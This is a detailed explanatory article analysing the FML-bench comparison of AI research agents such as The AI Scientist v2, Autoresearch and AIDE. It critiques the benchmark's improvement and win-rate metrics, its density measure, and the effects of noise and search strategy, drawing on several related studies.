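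The AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.040 on this task, which means it removed 4% of the error, lowering it from 1.328 to about 1.275. The best of the three rounds removed 11.8%, leaving an error of about 1.171, so the other two must have gained almost nothing.

#### What counts as a large improvement

Causal network recovery and the unlearning task also have no worst value, and the benchmark treats them the same way. The improvement on these three tasks cannot exceed 1, because none of the three metrics can fall below 0, although Zou and colleagues describe it as having no upper limit.

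But the highest possible improvement differs widely between tasks. On CausalML, an agent that eliminated all the error would get an improvement of 1. On the fairness task with census data, the score is the difference between two groups' rates of favorable predictions. The baseline difference is 0.173 and the worst possible is 1, so an agent that eliminated the difference would get an improvement of only 0.173.

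A high number can also exaggerate progress. The unlearning task uses a statistical test to compare the edited language model with one that never saw the facts the edited model is supposed to forget. The score is −log<sub>10</sub>(*p*), where *p* is the test's p-value, and the baseline is 166.8. An improvement of 0.9 would lower this to about 16.7, a p-value of about 2 × 10<sup>−17</sup>, so the test would still distinguish the two models with near certainty.

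An average over all 18 tasks therefore gives some tasks much more influence than others. Zou and colleagues caution that the average mixes different scales on the three tasks without a worst value. The fairness example shows that the problem also affects tasks with a natural range.

#### Results below the baseline

The formula counts any result below the baseline as zero. This is reasonable for someone who could keep the original code, but it makes averages look slightly better than they are. Suppose three rounds change accuracy by +6, −5 and +2 points. The true average gain is 1 point, but the formula gives 2.7.

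Even edits with no real effect can produce a positive average improvement, because losses count as zero. If test scores vary by chance around the baseline with a standard deviation of σ, the expected improvement is about 0.4σ. If σ is one percentage point, this is 0.004, which is negligible compared with v2's 0.245 on ColoredMNIST but not on tasks where agents gain only one or two percentage points.

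### Pairwise win-rate

The second measure avoids the problem of scale by considering only which agent did better. Agent *A* beats agent *B* on a task if its test score is strictly better, by any margin. A tie counts as a win for neither. The win-rate is the share of comparisons that an agent wins:

*win-rate* = *wins* / ((*K* − 1) × *N*)

Here *K* is the number of agents and *N* is the number of tasks. With six agents and 18 tasks, each agent has 5 × 18 = 90 comparisons.

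The published figures do not quite fit this definition. The AI Scientist v2 has a win-rate of 58.5%, but the closest possible values with 90 comparisons are 57.8% (52 wins) and 58.9% (53 wins). The figure matches 158 wins out of 270, which suggests that Zou and colleagues compared the agents separately in each of the three rounds.

Each task has equal weight in the win-rate, so the unlearning task cannot dominate it. Results below the baseline keep their order instead of all becoming zero. But the win-rate doesn't measure the size of a difference. An agent that beats another by a tenth of a percentage point on ten tasks and loses by 30 points on the remaining eight has more wins, though most people would prefer the other agent.

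## What did the agents do once they ran on equal terms?

The simplest agent nearly tied with the most complex one. Autoresearch, which follows a single line of edits and keeps only improvements, had an average normalized test improvement of 0.192. The AI Scientist v2, which grows a search tree in four stages and keeps a journal, averaged 0.193. This difference is far smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Their win rates were 57.4% and 58.5%, respectively.

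The table shows the averages that Zou and colleagues report for all six agents. The last two columns are based on validation scores.

| Agent | Search | Average improvement | Step of first improvement | Share of gain from last 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree in four stages | 0.193 | 16 | 30% |
| Autoresearch | Single line of edits | 0.192 | 9 | 19% |
| AIDE | Tree | 0.178 | 11 | 12% |
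| OpenEvolve | Several populations | 0.151 | 15 | 22% |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate chains | 0.132 | 13 | 11% |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 16 | 32% |

The three tree searches finished first, third and joint last, so the structure of the search does not explain the ranking by itself. Theoretical sophistication does not explain it either, since AIRA uses the most principled selection rule of the six.

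Of the two leaders, Autoresearch found its first improvement sooner than any other agent, while v2 started slowest and made more of its progress late. This may be because v2 reserves its first 30 steps for a basic implementation and tuning.

The agents also made somewhat different kinds of changes. One PhD student classified a sample of 1,620 edits by hand. Every agent mostly changed the training method, such as the loss function or the optimizer. But v2 changed the network's architecture more than the others did, while AIRA and OpenEvolve more often changed how the program handles data.

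Much of the ranking depends on a few tasks. One task is to hide which images were in the training data, and the attack on the baseline has an AUC 0.32 above guessing. Autoresearch cut this margin to about 0.03 on average, and AIDE and v2 also removed most of it, but the other three agents barely changed it. This task and one of the continual-learning tasks account for 71% of v2's lead over v1. Without these two tasks, the six agents' averages would range only from 0.143 to 0.165, and Autoresearch would be level with OpenEvolve.

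### When does greedy search work?

Zou and colleagues attribute the near-tie to differences between tasks. When small edits often help, a greedy agent like Autoresearch can make repeated gains without using steps on uncertain ideas. But on tasks where small edits rarely help, progress may depend on a program that scores worse at first. Autoresearch discards such a program, while a tree-based or population-based agent can keep it and improve it later.

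To test this explanation, Zou and colleagues defined a measure called opportunity density. For each run, they take all the steps that beat the baseline and compute:

*density* = Σ *improvement<sub>k</sub>* / Σ (*d<sub>k</sub>* / *d*<sub>max</sub>)

Here *d<sub>k</sub>* is the distance between the code at step *k* and the baseline code, after a model called GraphCodeBERT has converted both to vectors, and *d*<sub>max</sub> is the largest such distance in the run. For example, suppose two steps beat the baseline score, one by 0.04 at half the maximum distance and the other by 0.06 at the full distance. The density is then (0.04 + 0.06) / (0.5 + 1) = 0.067.

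Each task's density is the average over all 18 runs on that task. The nine tasks above the median of 0.1315 are classed as dense, including unlearning (1.207) and defending against poisoned data (0.573). The nine below it are classed as sparse, including learning image classes from a few examples (0.025).

The table compares the agents on the two groups. It includes AdaptiveSearch, a seventh agent that Zou and colleagues built after seeing these results. Some of the averages are calculated from the published results for each task.

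| Agent | Dense tasks | Sparse tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | 0.349 | 0.035 |
| AdaptiveSearch | 0.345 | 0.071 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 0.318 | 0.067 |
| AIDE | 0.300 | 0.056 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.239 | 0.062 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | 0.231 | 0.033 |
| AIRA | 0.219 | 0.044 |

Autoresearch fell from first on the dense tasks to sixth of seven on the sparse ones, the largest change in rank of any agent. This drop fits the explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it appears to be.

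#### What the density measures

The explanation is about how often edits help, but the formula mainly measures how much the successful ones help, because failed edits appear in neither sum. Suppose one run has a single success in 100 steps, worth 0.3, and another has 50 successes worth 0.02 each, all at the maximum distance. The first run has a density of 0.3 and the second 0.02, even though edits helped more often in the second.

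The scale of the metric also matters. On the task of detecting images unlike those in training, the baseline already scores 0.930 out of 1, so no improvement can exceed 0.07. A task like this will probably count as sparse even if progress is easy.

The label "dense" can be far from its intended meaning. The task of improving accuracy under a formal privacy guarantee counts as dense, with a density of 0.144, even though three of the six agents did not beat the baseline on the test in any round.

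#### Circularity

The density comes from the agents' own runs, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it reflects what the agents found rather than what was available to find. Autoresearch contributed a sixth of those runs, so when it does well on a task, it raises that task's density and makes the task more likely to fall in the group where Autoresearch looks strong.

Autoresearch's success may have moved the task with the privacy guarantee into the dense group. Autoresearch averaged 0.054 on that task, while no other agent exceeded 0.006, and the task's density is only slightly above the cutoff.

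A fairer test would measure each task before the agents run on it, for instance by making many small edits to the baseline and counting how many raise the validation score.

#### A closer look at the sparse tasks

Nearly all of v2's lead over Autoresearch on the sparse tasks comes from two of them. One is ColoredMNIST, where v2 improved accuracy by 24.5 points on average and Autoresearch by 6.7. OpenEvolve's best round on this task reached 74.1%, close to the 75% limit for a network that classifies by shape, while Autoresearch's best reached 41.6%. The other is a task on learning from unlabeled images, where v2 gained 11.3 points and Autoresearch 0.3. On the remaining seven sparse tasks, v2 averaged 0.036 and Autoresearch 0.035, and Autoresearch had the best result of the six original agents on two of them.

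On sparse tasks, Autoresearch found its first improvement at step 11 on average, the earliest of the six agents, and its best validation score at step 88, the latest, so it did not simply get stuck. It also had the largest gap between validation and test improvement on these tasks, at 0.023. Perhaps it kept accepting changes that raised the validation score by chance, since its rule accepts any increase, however small. That would be a different weakness of greedy search from discarding promising programs too early.

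Some of the evidence favors the original explanation. On sparse tasks, runs that made more of their gains in the second half tended to finish with better test results (correlation 0.242), which suggests that persistence matters more when progress is difficult. Autoresearch also leads v2 on six of the nine dense tasks, so its overall lead there does not depend on one or two unusual results.

### An agent that changes its strategy

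If greedy search works until it runs out of easy gains, an agent might do better by starting greedy and switching later. Zou and colleagues built AdaptiveSearch to test this:

1. The agent begins exactly like Autoresearch.
2. It looks back over a window of 50 steps. If its best normalized validation improvement has risen by no more than 0.025 in that time, it stops the greedy phase for good. The earliest possible switch comes after 51 steps.
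3. It starts up to three branches from the best programs so far and takes turns working on them. The first idea in each branch must use a different mechanism, so changing a setting is not enough.
4. Within each branch, it monitors how far the code has moved from the baseline and in how many directions. If progress stalls close to the baseline, the agent tries deeper changes. If it stalls while trying many directions, the agent returns to the most recent one that worked.

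AdaptiveSearch averaged 0.208, compared with 0.193 for v2 and 0.192 for Autoresearch. In the comparison of all seven agents, its win rate was 58.6%, against 56.2% for each of the other two. Its advantage over Autoresearch came entirely from the sparse tasks, as the explanation predicts.

However, Zou and colleagues designed AdaptiveSearch after seeing how the other agents performed on the 18 tasks, then tested it on those same tasks. It may therefore perform worse on new ones.

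AdaptiveSearch also had information that the other agents lacked. To decide whether a branch is still close to the baseline, it divides the branch's distance from the baseline by the greatest distance that any agent reached on that task in the 324 main runs. An agent facing a new task would not have this number. AdaptiveSearch uses it for the guidance in the second phase, but not for the decision to switch.

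Switching is only one of several differences between AdaptiveSearch and Autoresearch. The branches, the requirement for different mechanisms and the guidance within each branch could each have helped. To isolate the effect of switching, Zou and colleagues would need to compare AdaptiveSearch with a version that has all these features from the first step.

#### Branching on a fixed schedule

A separate experiment provides better evidence that branching helps. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, studied long runs of a general coding agent on 13 research and engineering tasks, such as packing shapes and designing a very small image classifier. On one task, eight runs from the same starting point leveled off at scores between 68.3 and 100. The programs within each run also tended to stay similar, according to a language model that compared their approaches.

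The paper's method starts four agents, continues with the best one, and branches again after one-third and two-thirds of the budget is used. These later branches keep the files but start with an empty conversation. With the same total budget and scores rescaled to a 0–1 range on each task, the method averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for a single long run and 0.54 for the best of four shorter independent runs.

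Cai and colleagues also tested the two parts separately on 11 of the tasks:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single run | 0.45 |
| Clearing the conversation only | 0.55 |
| Branching only | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.71 |

Branching therefore helped even when the agent kept its conversation. These results support the second phase of AdaptiveSearch more than its switching rule, because Cai and colleagues chose a fixed schedule to avoid having to detect stalled progress. The benefit of clearing the conversation may not carry over to FML-bench, where Autoresearch has no continuous conversation to clear.

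### Which behaviors went with success?

Zou and colleagues recorded 12 measures of how each run proceeded and used Spearman correlation to compare each measure with the run's final test improvement. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows seven of the measures.

| Measure | All tasks | Dense tasks | Sparse tasks |
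|---|---|---|---|
| Early gains (best validation improvement so far, averaged over all steps) | 0.784 | 0.830 | 0.589 |
| Step of first improvement | −0.291 | −0.437 | 0.017 |
| Reach (greatest distance from the baseline code) | 0.115 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Effective dimension (number of directions the search spreads across) | −0.140 | −0.122 | −0.065 |
| Spread (average distance from the center of the run's programs) | 0.094 | 0.081 | 0.077 |
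| Uniqueness (number of distinct groups of programs per valid step) | 0.012 | −0.050 | 0.026 |
| Tokens used | −0.005 | 0.087 | −0.067 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that success is associated with early progress and with searching deeply in few directions, but not with diversity or cost. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

#### Early progress

The correlation of 0.784 comes partly from how the score for early gains is defined. If two runs each make a single improvement at step 20, one of 0.2 and the other of 0.1, their scores for early gains are 0.162 and 0.081. Both improved at the same time, so the first run scores higher only because its improvement was larger. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and argue that it cannot explain such a strong correlation, but they do not estimate how much of the correlation it does explain.

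The step at which a run first improves is a cleaner measure because it ignores the size of the gain. Runs that improved sooner tended to finish higher, but only on dense tasks. Easy tasks may produce both early improvements and large final ones, so the correlation does not show that an agent would do better by trying to improve sooner.

#### Distance and direction

Effective dimension measures how evenly a run's programs spread across different directions:

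*effective dimension* = (Σ λ<sub>i</sub>)² / Σ λ<sub>i</sub>²

Each λ<sub>i</sub> is the amount of variation in one direction. The result is 1 if all the variation is in one direction and 2 if it is split equally between two.

The correlations for reach and effective dimension are weak, with p-values of 0.039 and 0.011. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two quantities were unrelated. With 12 independent tests and a threshold of 0.05, there would be a 46% chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0042. Neither measure meets that threshold, though both measures of early progress do. The real uncertainty is greater, because the 324 runs cover only 18 tasks and runs on the same task are not independent.

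Neither measure's correlation is significant within the dense or sparse tasks alone. The smaller samples could explain this for effective dimension on dense tasks, where the correlation is nearly as strong as it is overall. But the correlation for reach almost disappears in both groups. Five of the six agents moved farther from the baseline on dense tasks, where improvements were also larger, so combining the groups can create a correlation that hardly exists within either one. Reach may also depend on code length, because a program's vector is a sum over its sections.

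The agents' averages don't show a clear pattern either. The AI Scientist v1 had a greater reach than Autoresearch (123 versus 111) and almost the same effective dimension (1.78 versus 1.71), but it tied for last. AIDE finished third with a reach of only 73 and an effective dimension of 2.97.

Reach and effective dimension also overlap, because a single edit very far from the baseline can affect both. It increases reach, and it can bring effective dimension close to 1 because most of the variation then lies in that one direction. A run that looks "focused" may therefore contain one extreme change rather than consistent movement in one direction.

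### Does diversity help?

Neither measure of diversity was significantly related to performance. Zou and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, using a measure with the same formula as spread.

The new result is good evidence against a strong relationship but not against a weak one. Even if all the runs were independent, a correlation of 0.094 would be compatible with true values from about −0.02 to 0.20. The correlation is also nearly as large as the 0.115 for reach, so the two results don't justify concluding that distance matters and spread does not.

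#### An experiment that reduced diversity

Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, found that diversity does help on MLE-bench, a set of 75 tasks based on competitions from the data science site Kaggle. They measured the diversity of an agent's plans before it wrote any code. For each task, they recorded which type of model the agent planned to use in each of its first ideas, up to five, and computed the entropy of these choices:

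*H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of plans that use model type *i*. *H* is 0 if every plan uses the same type and 2 if the plans are divided equally among four types.

Across 11,000 runs, agents with more diverse plans won medals more often, with a correlation of 0.57. An agent won a medal if its score would have earned one against the human competitors. But the agents used six backbone models, and the three best-performing models also produced more diverse plans. The correlation could therefore reflect the models' general ability.

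Audran-Reiss and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment on 22 of the tasks, using DeepSeek R1 as the backbone model and ten runs per task. Their normal prompts encouraged variety, included the agent's earlier ideas and called for increasingly complex solutions. In the altered prompts, they removed the encouragement and the requests for complexity, and told the agent to propose ideas similar to its earlier ones. With this change, the share of tasks on which the agent planned at most two types of model rose from 40% to 70%.

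| Search | Medal rate with normal prompts | Medal rate with similar ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy tree search | 45.5% | 38.6% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 47.0% | 38.6% |

This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the backbone model and the search rule stayed the same. However, about half of the decline came from two tasks on converting written text to its spoken form. The agents with less diversity repeatedly tried to use the same language model, T5, and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried other approaches that worked. On these tasks, diversity helped mainly by giving agents alternatives when they could not implement an idea.

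In a further experiment, Audran-Reiss and colleagues removed the three features that encourage diversity from the greedy agent's prompts, but did not ask for similar ideas. They then varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. The medal rate stayed between 44% and 46% at every temperature, about the same as with the normal prompts. So the harm seems to have come from asking the agent for similar ideas, and the usual encouragement to be diverse may have added little.

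#### Why the results can differ

The findings from MLE-bench and FML-bench are compatible. On MLE-bench, an agent must build a solution from nothing, so a series of failed ideas can leave it with no valid result. The share of attempts that produced a valid submission fell from 98% to between 90% and 92% when the ideas were similar. On FML-bench, the agent starts with working code and can always return to it, so varying its ideas to guard against failed implementations is less useful.

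The studies also measure different things. Five plans can use five types of model, while 100 edits to one training program may all keep the same type. GraphCodeBERT might rate two edits as very different when they express the same idea, or as similar when they express different ideas.

The agents on FML-bench may also have been too similar to show the effect of diversity. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, analyzed 219,655 research ideas from five agent designs and five language models. They measured breadth as the average distance between ideas in a research area, which was 0.554 for the agents' ideas and 0.599 for human papers. GPT-5.4, which the six FML-bench agents used, produced the narrowest range of ideas of the five models, at 0.518. Tang and Yang did not test the ideas in experiments, so their study does not show whether a broader range would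 have improved performance.

One way to find out is to vary how ideas are generated while keeping the rest of the agent the same. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) does this with an idea generator called CAR. The same agent ran the experiments for CAR and competing methods on FML-bench-Lite, and CAR had the highest win rate of the AI methods. Its ideas also had more novel methods than those from The AI Scientist or a single prompt. But ideas that are each novel can still resemble one another, so even this result does not show that a more varied search would do better.

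## Can the differences be credited to search strategy alone?

The differences can be credited only partly to search strategy. FML-bench's shared infrastructure rules out the code editor as an explanation, but the main experiment changes the agents' prompts, memory and available actions along with their search topology. The gap between the best and worst agents is too large to be chance on these 18 tasks, but the top three are too close together to rank.

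### How different are the two leaders?

The near-tie between Autoresearch and The AI Scientist v2 is weak evidence that hill-climbing and tree search perform similarly, because in FML-bench the two agents choose the next program to edit in almost the same way. Autoresearch always edits the best program it has found, and the port of v2 always edits the best program in its current stage. As long as each stage starts from the best program so far, v2's tree is little more than a record of its attempts.

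The agents differ mainly in that v2 has a journal and stages, while Autoresearch tries to repair crashes. They nearly tied, which suggests that the journal and stages added little on average but is weak evidence about tree search.

AIDE, which finished third, also improves its best working program most of the time, while the other three agents more often build on weaker programs. So the three greediest agents took the top three places, and the rule for choosing which program to improve may matter more than the shape of the search. The same three were the only agents to make much progress on hiding which images were in the training data.

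However, this pattern is easy to find in hindsight. If the ranking were random, three particular agents would take the top three places one time in 20, and there are many ways to group six agents. A better test is to change one part of an agent at a time.

### Changing the operators and the search rule separately

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, starting from AIDE. They divided an agent into a search policy, which selects the program to work on, and a set of operators. The operators include the prompts for drafting, improving and debugging, and a memory operator that determines which earlier results the model sees.

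The experiments tested the agents on MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 Kaggle competitions. Each run lasted 24 hours on one graphics processor. The main experiments used DeepSeek R1 as the backbone model, with 20 runs per task.

The first experiment kept AIDE's operators but replaced its greedy selection policy with Monte Carlo tree search at three levels of exploration, and then with evolutionary search. The medal rate barely changed.

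They then designed new operators, with three main changes:

- The prompts ask for simple changes at first and more ambitious ones after several attempts at improving the same program.
- When the model proposes an improvement, it sees only earlier attempts to improve that program. When it debugs, it sees the whole chain of previous repairs.
- The prompts encourage the model to reason for longer, and its output roughly doubled in length.

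| Operators | Search policy | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE's | Greedy | 39.8% |
| New | Greedy | 45.5% |
| New | Monte Carlo tree search | 47.0% |

The new operators added 5.7 percentage points to the medal rate, and the new policy added 1.5. In a later evaluation on the same tasks, also with 20 runs each, the greedy agent's medal rate had a standard error of 1.5 points. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the value that unlimited runs would give. If the agents in the table vary by the same amount, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The operators' effect is then 2.7 standard errors, which is clearly distinguishable from chance, while the policy's effect is 0.7 standard errors and could easily be chance.

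The paper's abstract reports a rise from 39.6% to 47.7% for the best combination of policy and operators. An appendix appears to give 47.7% as the score of the greedy agent with OpenAI's o3, so Monte Carlo tree search may have contributed nothing to that result.

Toledo and colleagues conclude that policy and operators have to suit each other. This is plausible because a policy that explores many programs gains little if the model generates similar edits to all of them. But a difference of 1.5 points is weak evidence that the new operators made exploration worthwhile.

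The same study strongly supports FML-bench's decision to share infrastructure. When Toledo and colleagues ran AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview in their own environment, its medal rate was 45.9%, compared with 35.2% in the original MLE-bench evaluation. That difference is larger than the effect of the new operators and the new policy combined.

### Later tests of search rules

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested search rules with newer models and a more capable way of editing code. In their main experiments, each new program came from a coding session in which the model could inspect the data, run commands and fix its own errors. They compared four rules over 24 hours:

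- continue from the latest program
- continue from the best program
- balance good programs against rarely tried ones
- start from nothing every time

No rule was significantly better than another. The largest gap was 2.7 percentile points, where a percentile is the share of human competitors the agent beat. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −1.4 to 6.6, so a moderate effect remains possible.

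They then removed the external search rule and let the model work in a single session for the whole 24 hours. This agent won medals significantly more often than agents with any of the four rules, although its average percentile was not significantly higher than that of two of them. The largest effect in the study came from giving the model direct access to files and commands.

These results suggest limits to how well FML-bench's ranking generalizes. Its shared editor can't inspect files or run code, so the external strategy has to do work that a model in a coding session can do itself. With a better editor, the six strategies might differ less or rank in a different order.

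Other studies did find effects of the search rule. *TREX* (2026), which automates the fine-tuning of language models, reports steadier progress with Monte Carlo tree search than with greedy or sequential search, but tested this on only two tasks. *Arbor* (2026) used agents to make AI systems run faster, and changed the search policy while keeping the agent, tools and hardware the same. With a bandit rule, which is a formula for dividing attempts between options, the agent needed a quarter as many lines of code per percentage point of improvement as when it directed the search itself, and this result was much more consistent. A depth-first policy led the agent to rewrite low-level code that the self-directed agent never changed. Search policies can therefore change how an agent works in ways that a comparison of average scores would miss.

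#### Memory

Studies of memory also disagree. Toledo and colleagues found that AIDE performed almost as well without its memory. *MARS* (2026) reports that its agent's performance dropped drastically without memory, on a set of the same size from the same benchmark. AIDE's memory is a running summary of earlier designs and scores, while the MARS agent's memory contains lessons drawn from comparing new solutions with the best one so far.

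The value of memory therefore seems to depend on what the agent stores and how it uses that information, so neither study shows how much v2's journal helped on FML-bench. Zou and colleagues could find out by running v2 without its journal and Autoresearch with one. With three rounds on each of the 18 tasks, this would take 108 more runs.

### Baselines with almost no strategy

FML-bench compares strategies with one another but has no control that lacks a strategy. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two simple methods that could fill this role:

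- **Independent sampling** asks the model for many separate programs and keeps the best.
- **Sequential sampling** asks for a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran and asks for another batch. It does not favor programs with better scores.

These methods were compared with AIDE and ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system similar to OpenEvolve. The table shows how often each simple method matched or beat the more complex one.

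| Problems | Budget per problem | Complex method | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Kaggle competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Combinatorial optimization | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The Kaggle competitions are the closest to FML-bench's tasks. AIDE beat independent sampling on eight of the ten, so using earlier results seems to help. But sequential sampling, which chooses earlier results at random, did about as well as AIDE. This suggests that careful selection adds little. The evidence is limited because there were few problems, and Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem.

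An equivalent control for FML-bench would make 100 independent edits to the baseline code and keep the one with the best validation score. If this control came close to the six agents, most of their improvement would come from having 100 attempts.

#### The effect of the prompt

Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve with two different prompts on the problem of packing circles into a square. The default prompt includes the best known result and advice on where to put large and small circles. ShinkaEvolve matched its previously published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that contained little expert knowledge. The search algorithm was the same with both prompts, though three runs are too few to measure the effect precisely.

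FML-bench gives every agent the same task description, which prevents the most obvious version of this problem, but each agent still adds its own instructions. If v2's prompt for creative research elicits better ideas from GPT-5.4, the benefit is credited to v2's search strategy even though the tree search did not produce it.

The way people set up a problem can matter more than the prompt. On one mathematical bound, all the methods improved the previous record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, where lower is better. When the researchers reformulated the problem to allow a larger class of solutions, every method reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first. FML-bench controls for this by letting all agents edit the same files.

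### How much of the ranking is noise?

Zou and colleagues report the average and spread of each agent's three rounds on every task. The spread appears to be the standard deviation. For example, v2 scored about 0.197, 0 and 0 on causal network recovery, and the standard deviation of those scores is 0.114, which matches the published spread.

If the results on different tasks vary independently, the standard error of an agent's overall average is:

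*standard error* = (1/18) √(Σ *s<sub>i</sub>*² / 3)

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the standard deviation on task *i*. For v2, the squared standard deviations add up to 0.173. Dividing that sum by 3 gives 0.058, and dividing the square root of that, 0.240, by 18 gives 0.013. Two-thirds of the 0.173 comes from one task, continual learning without stored examples, where v2's results varied widely.

The table gives the same calculation for all six agents. The last two columns leave out that continual-learning task and the task of hiding the training images, which together produced most of v2's lead over v1.

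| Agent | Average improvement | Standard error | Average without the two tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 0.193 | 0.013 | 0.165 | 0.008 |
| Autoresearch | 0.192 | 0.010 | 0.157 | 0.007 |
| AIDE | 0.178 | 0.012 | 0.160 | 0.012 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.157 | 0.010 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | 0.132 | 0.003 | 0.145 | 0.003 |
| AIRA | 0.132 | 0.010 | 0.143 | 0.011 |

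The standard error of the difference between two agents is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For v2 and Autoresearch it is 0.017, and the difference is only 0.001. v2 leads AIDE by 0.015, or 0.8 standard errors. Both differences are too small for the data to rank the top three agents.

v2's leads over the bottom three are more convincing, at 2.5 standard errors over OpenEvolve, 3.6 over AIRA and 4.5 over v1. These estimates are rough because a standard deviation from three rounds is imprecise, and because counting losses as zero hides some of the variation.

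Zou and colleagues designed the agent AdaptiveSearch after the main experiment, and its lead over v2 is also uncertain. It averaged 0.015 more than v2, which is only 1.1 times the standard error of v2's average, before counting the uncertainty in AdaptiveSearch's own average.

#### How the choice of tasks affects the ranking

Without the two tasks, only one of the 15 differences between agents exceeds two standard errors (v2's lead over v1, at 2.2), and one such difference among 15 could easily occur by chance.

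The larger gaps in the full results may still be real. On the task of hiding the training images, all three leading agents improved substantially in every round.

We can estimate how two agents would compare on new tasks by treating the 18 tasks as a sample and measuring how much the difference between the agents varies from task to task. This gives v2's lead of 0.061 over v1 a standard error of 0.031. The lead is clear on these 18 tasks, but it is less certain to hold on new ones, because it is only about two standard errors above zero when the choice of tasks is taken into account.

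The ranking also changes if we rank by the median task instead of the average. AIDE then comes first at 0.091, followed by v2 at 0.090 and OpenEvolve at 0.080. Autoresearch drops to fourth at 0.068, because more of its average comes from a few large gains.

#### How many rounds would be enough?

If the true difference between v2 and AIDE is 0.015, an experiment with this much variation would need about 33 rounds per task, instead of three, to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance threshold.

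Toledo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about MLE-bench. They used the results of 20 runs per task to estimate which rankings a smaller experiment might have produced, and found that the order of the agents could change considerably. They recommend at least ten runs per task and preferably 20, even if this means fewer tasks.

### When noisy scores steer the search

Noise can also change where an agent searches, because agents choose programs by their measured scores. Removing the averaging over several training runs can therefore affect the search as well as the precision of the scores.

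With noise of one percentage point, the best of 100 equally good programs appears about 2.5 points better than it is. Averaging four training runs of each program halves this to about 1.25 points, so an agent that averages is less likely to mistake noise for a real improvement.

When some programs really are better, Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much an agent should expect to gain by choosing the one with the highest score:

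*expected true gain* = κ *s*² / √(*s*² + *e*²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the programs' true quality, and *e* is the standard deviation of the noise. The number κ depends on how many programs the agent compares, and is about 2.51 for 100 programs and 1.97 for 25. The formula assumes that quality and noise are normally distributed.

Averaging four runs takes four times as much computation as a single run, so a fair comparison is between 100 programs with one run each and 25 programs with four runs each. The table applies the formula to both cases, with noise of one percentage point per run.

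| Spread in true quality (*s*) | True gain, 100 programs run once | True gain, 25 programs run four times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 1 point | 1.77 | 1.76 |
| 2 points | 4.49 | 3.81 |

Averaging is worth the extra runs when the noise is larger than the real differences between programs, but not when it is smaller. The best policy therefore varies by task. If FML-bench allowed averaging but still counted four runs as one step, an agent could test all 100 programs four times each and do better in every row.

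#### Evidence from real searches

Hu and Tang tested loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a new version if it scores better. When the loops scored each version on 16 questions, their final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

However, better measurement didn't always improve the result. Scoring on more questions improved the true final accuracy on TREC, a question-classification task, but not on GSM8K, a set of math problems. Stricter rules for accepting a change did not beat keeping any improvement. So the lack of averaging on FML-bench probably inflated validation scores, but may not have reduced the final test scores by much.

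Noise can also make a greedy search too conservative. Suppose Autoresearch's best program has a true accuracy of 62% but scored 64% by luck. Autoresearch will reject a new program with a true accuracy of 63% unless it also gets a lucky score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Their results are consistent with it but do not show how much real progress it prevents.

Toledo and colleagues provide some evidence that noisy validation hurts greedy agents more. When they let agents use the test score instead of the validation score, both during the search and to choose the final program, the medal rate rose by 15 points for the greedy agent with the new operators and by 9.4 points for Monte Carlo tree search. Using the test score only for the final choice gave Monte Carlo tree search the whole gain but the greedy agent only part of it, so misleading validation scores had also led the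 greedy agent to search in worse places.

#### Which agents lost precision?

The AI Scientist v2 probably lost little, but AIRA may have lost more. AIRA's original prompts ask for five-fold cross-validation, which trains a model on five different splits of the data and averages the scores. On FML-bench, AIRA instead receives the result of one validation command per step. This change could have contributed to its low rank. However, the five splits share much of their data, so averaging their scores removes less noise than averaging five independent measurements would.

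### Do the model, budget and ports favor some strategies?

#### One backbone model

Every agent in the main experiment used GPT-5.4, so differences between models cannot explain the ranking. But a strategy might suit GPT-5.4 better than it suits other models.

Zou and colleagues ran Autoresearch with three models to see how much the choice of model matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average and median improvement and won the most tasks. GPT-5.4 came close on the average but had a much lower median, because it relied on occasional large gains. It also made its gains late. Claude Opus 4.6 improved fastest at first, then leveled off.

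These differences could affect the comparison with v2. Autoresearch's average with GPT-5.4 depends on a few large gains, which makes the near-tie fragile. Autoresearch would have averaged higher with Gemini, but v2 might have improved even more. Testing one strategy with three models and six strategies with one model cannot show how strategy and model interact.

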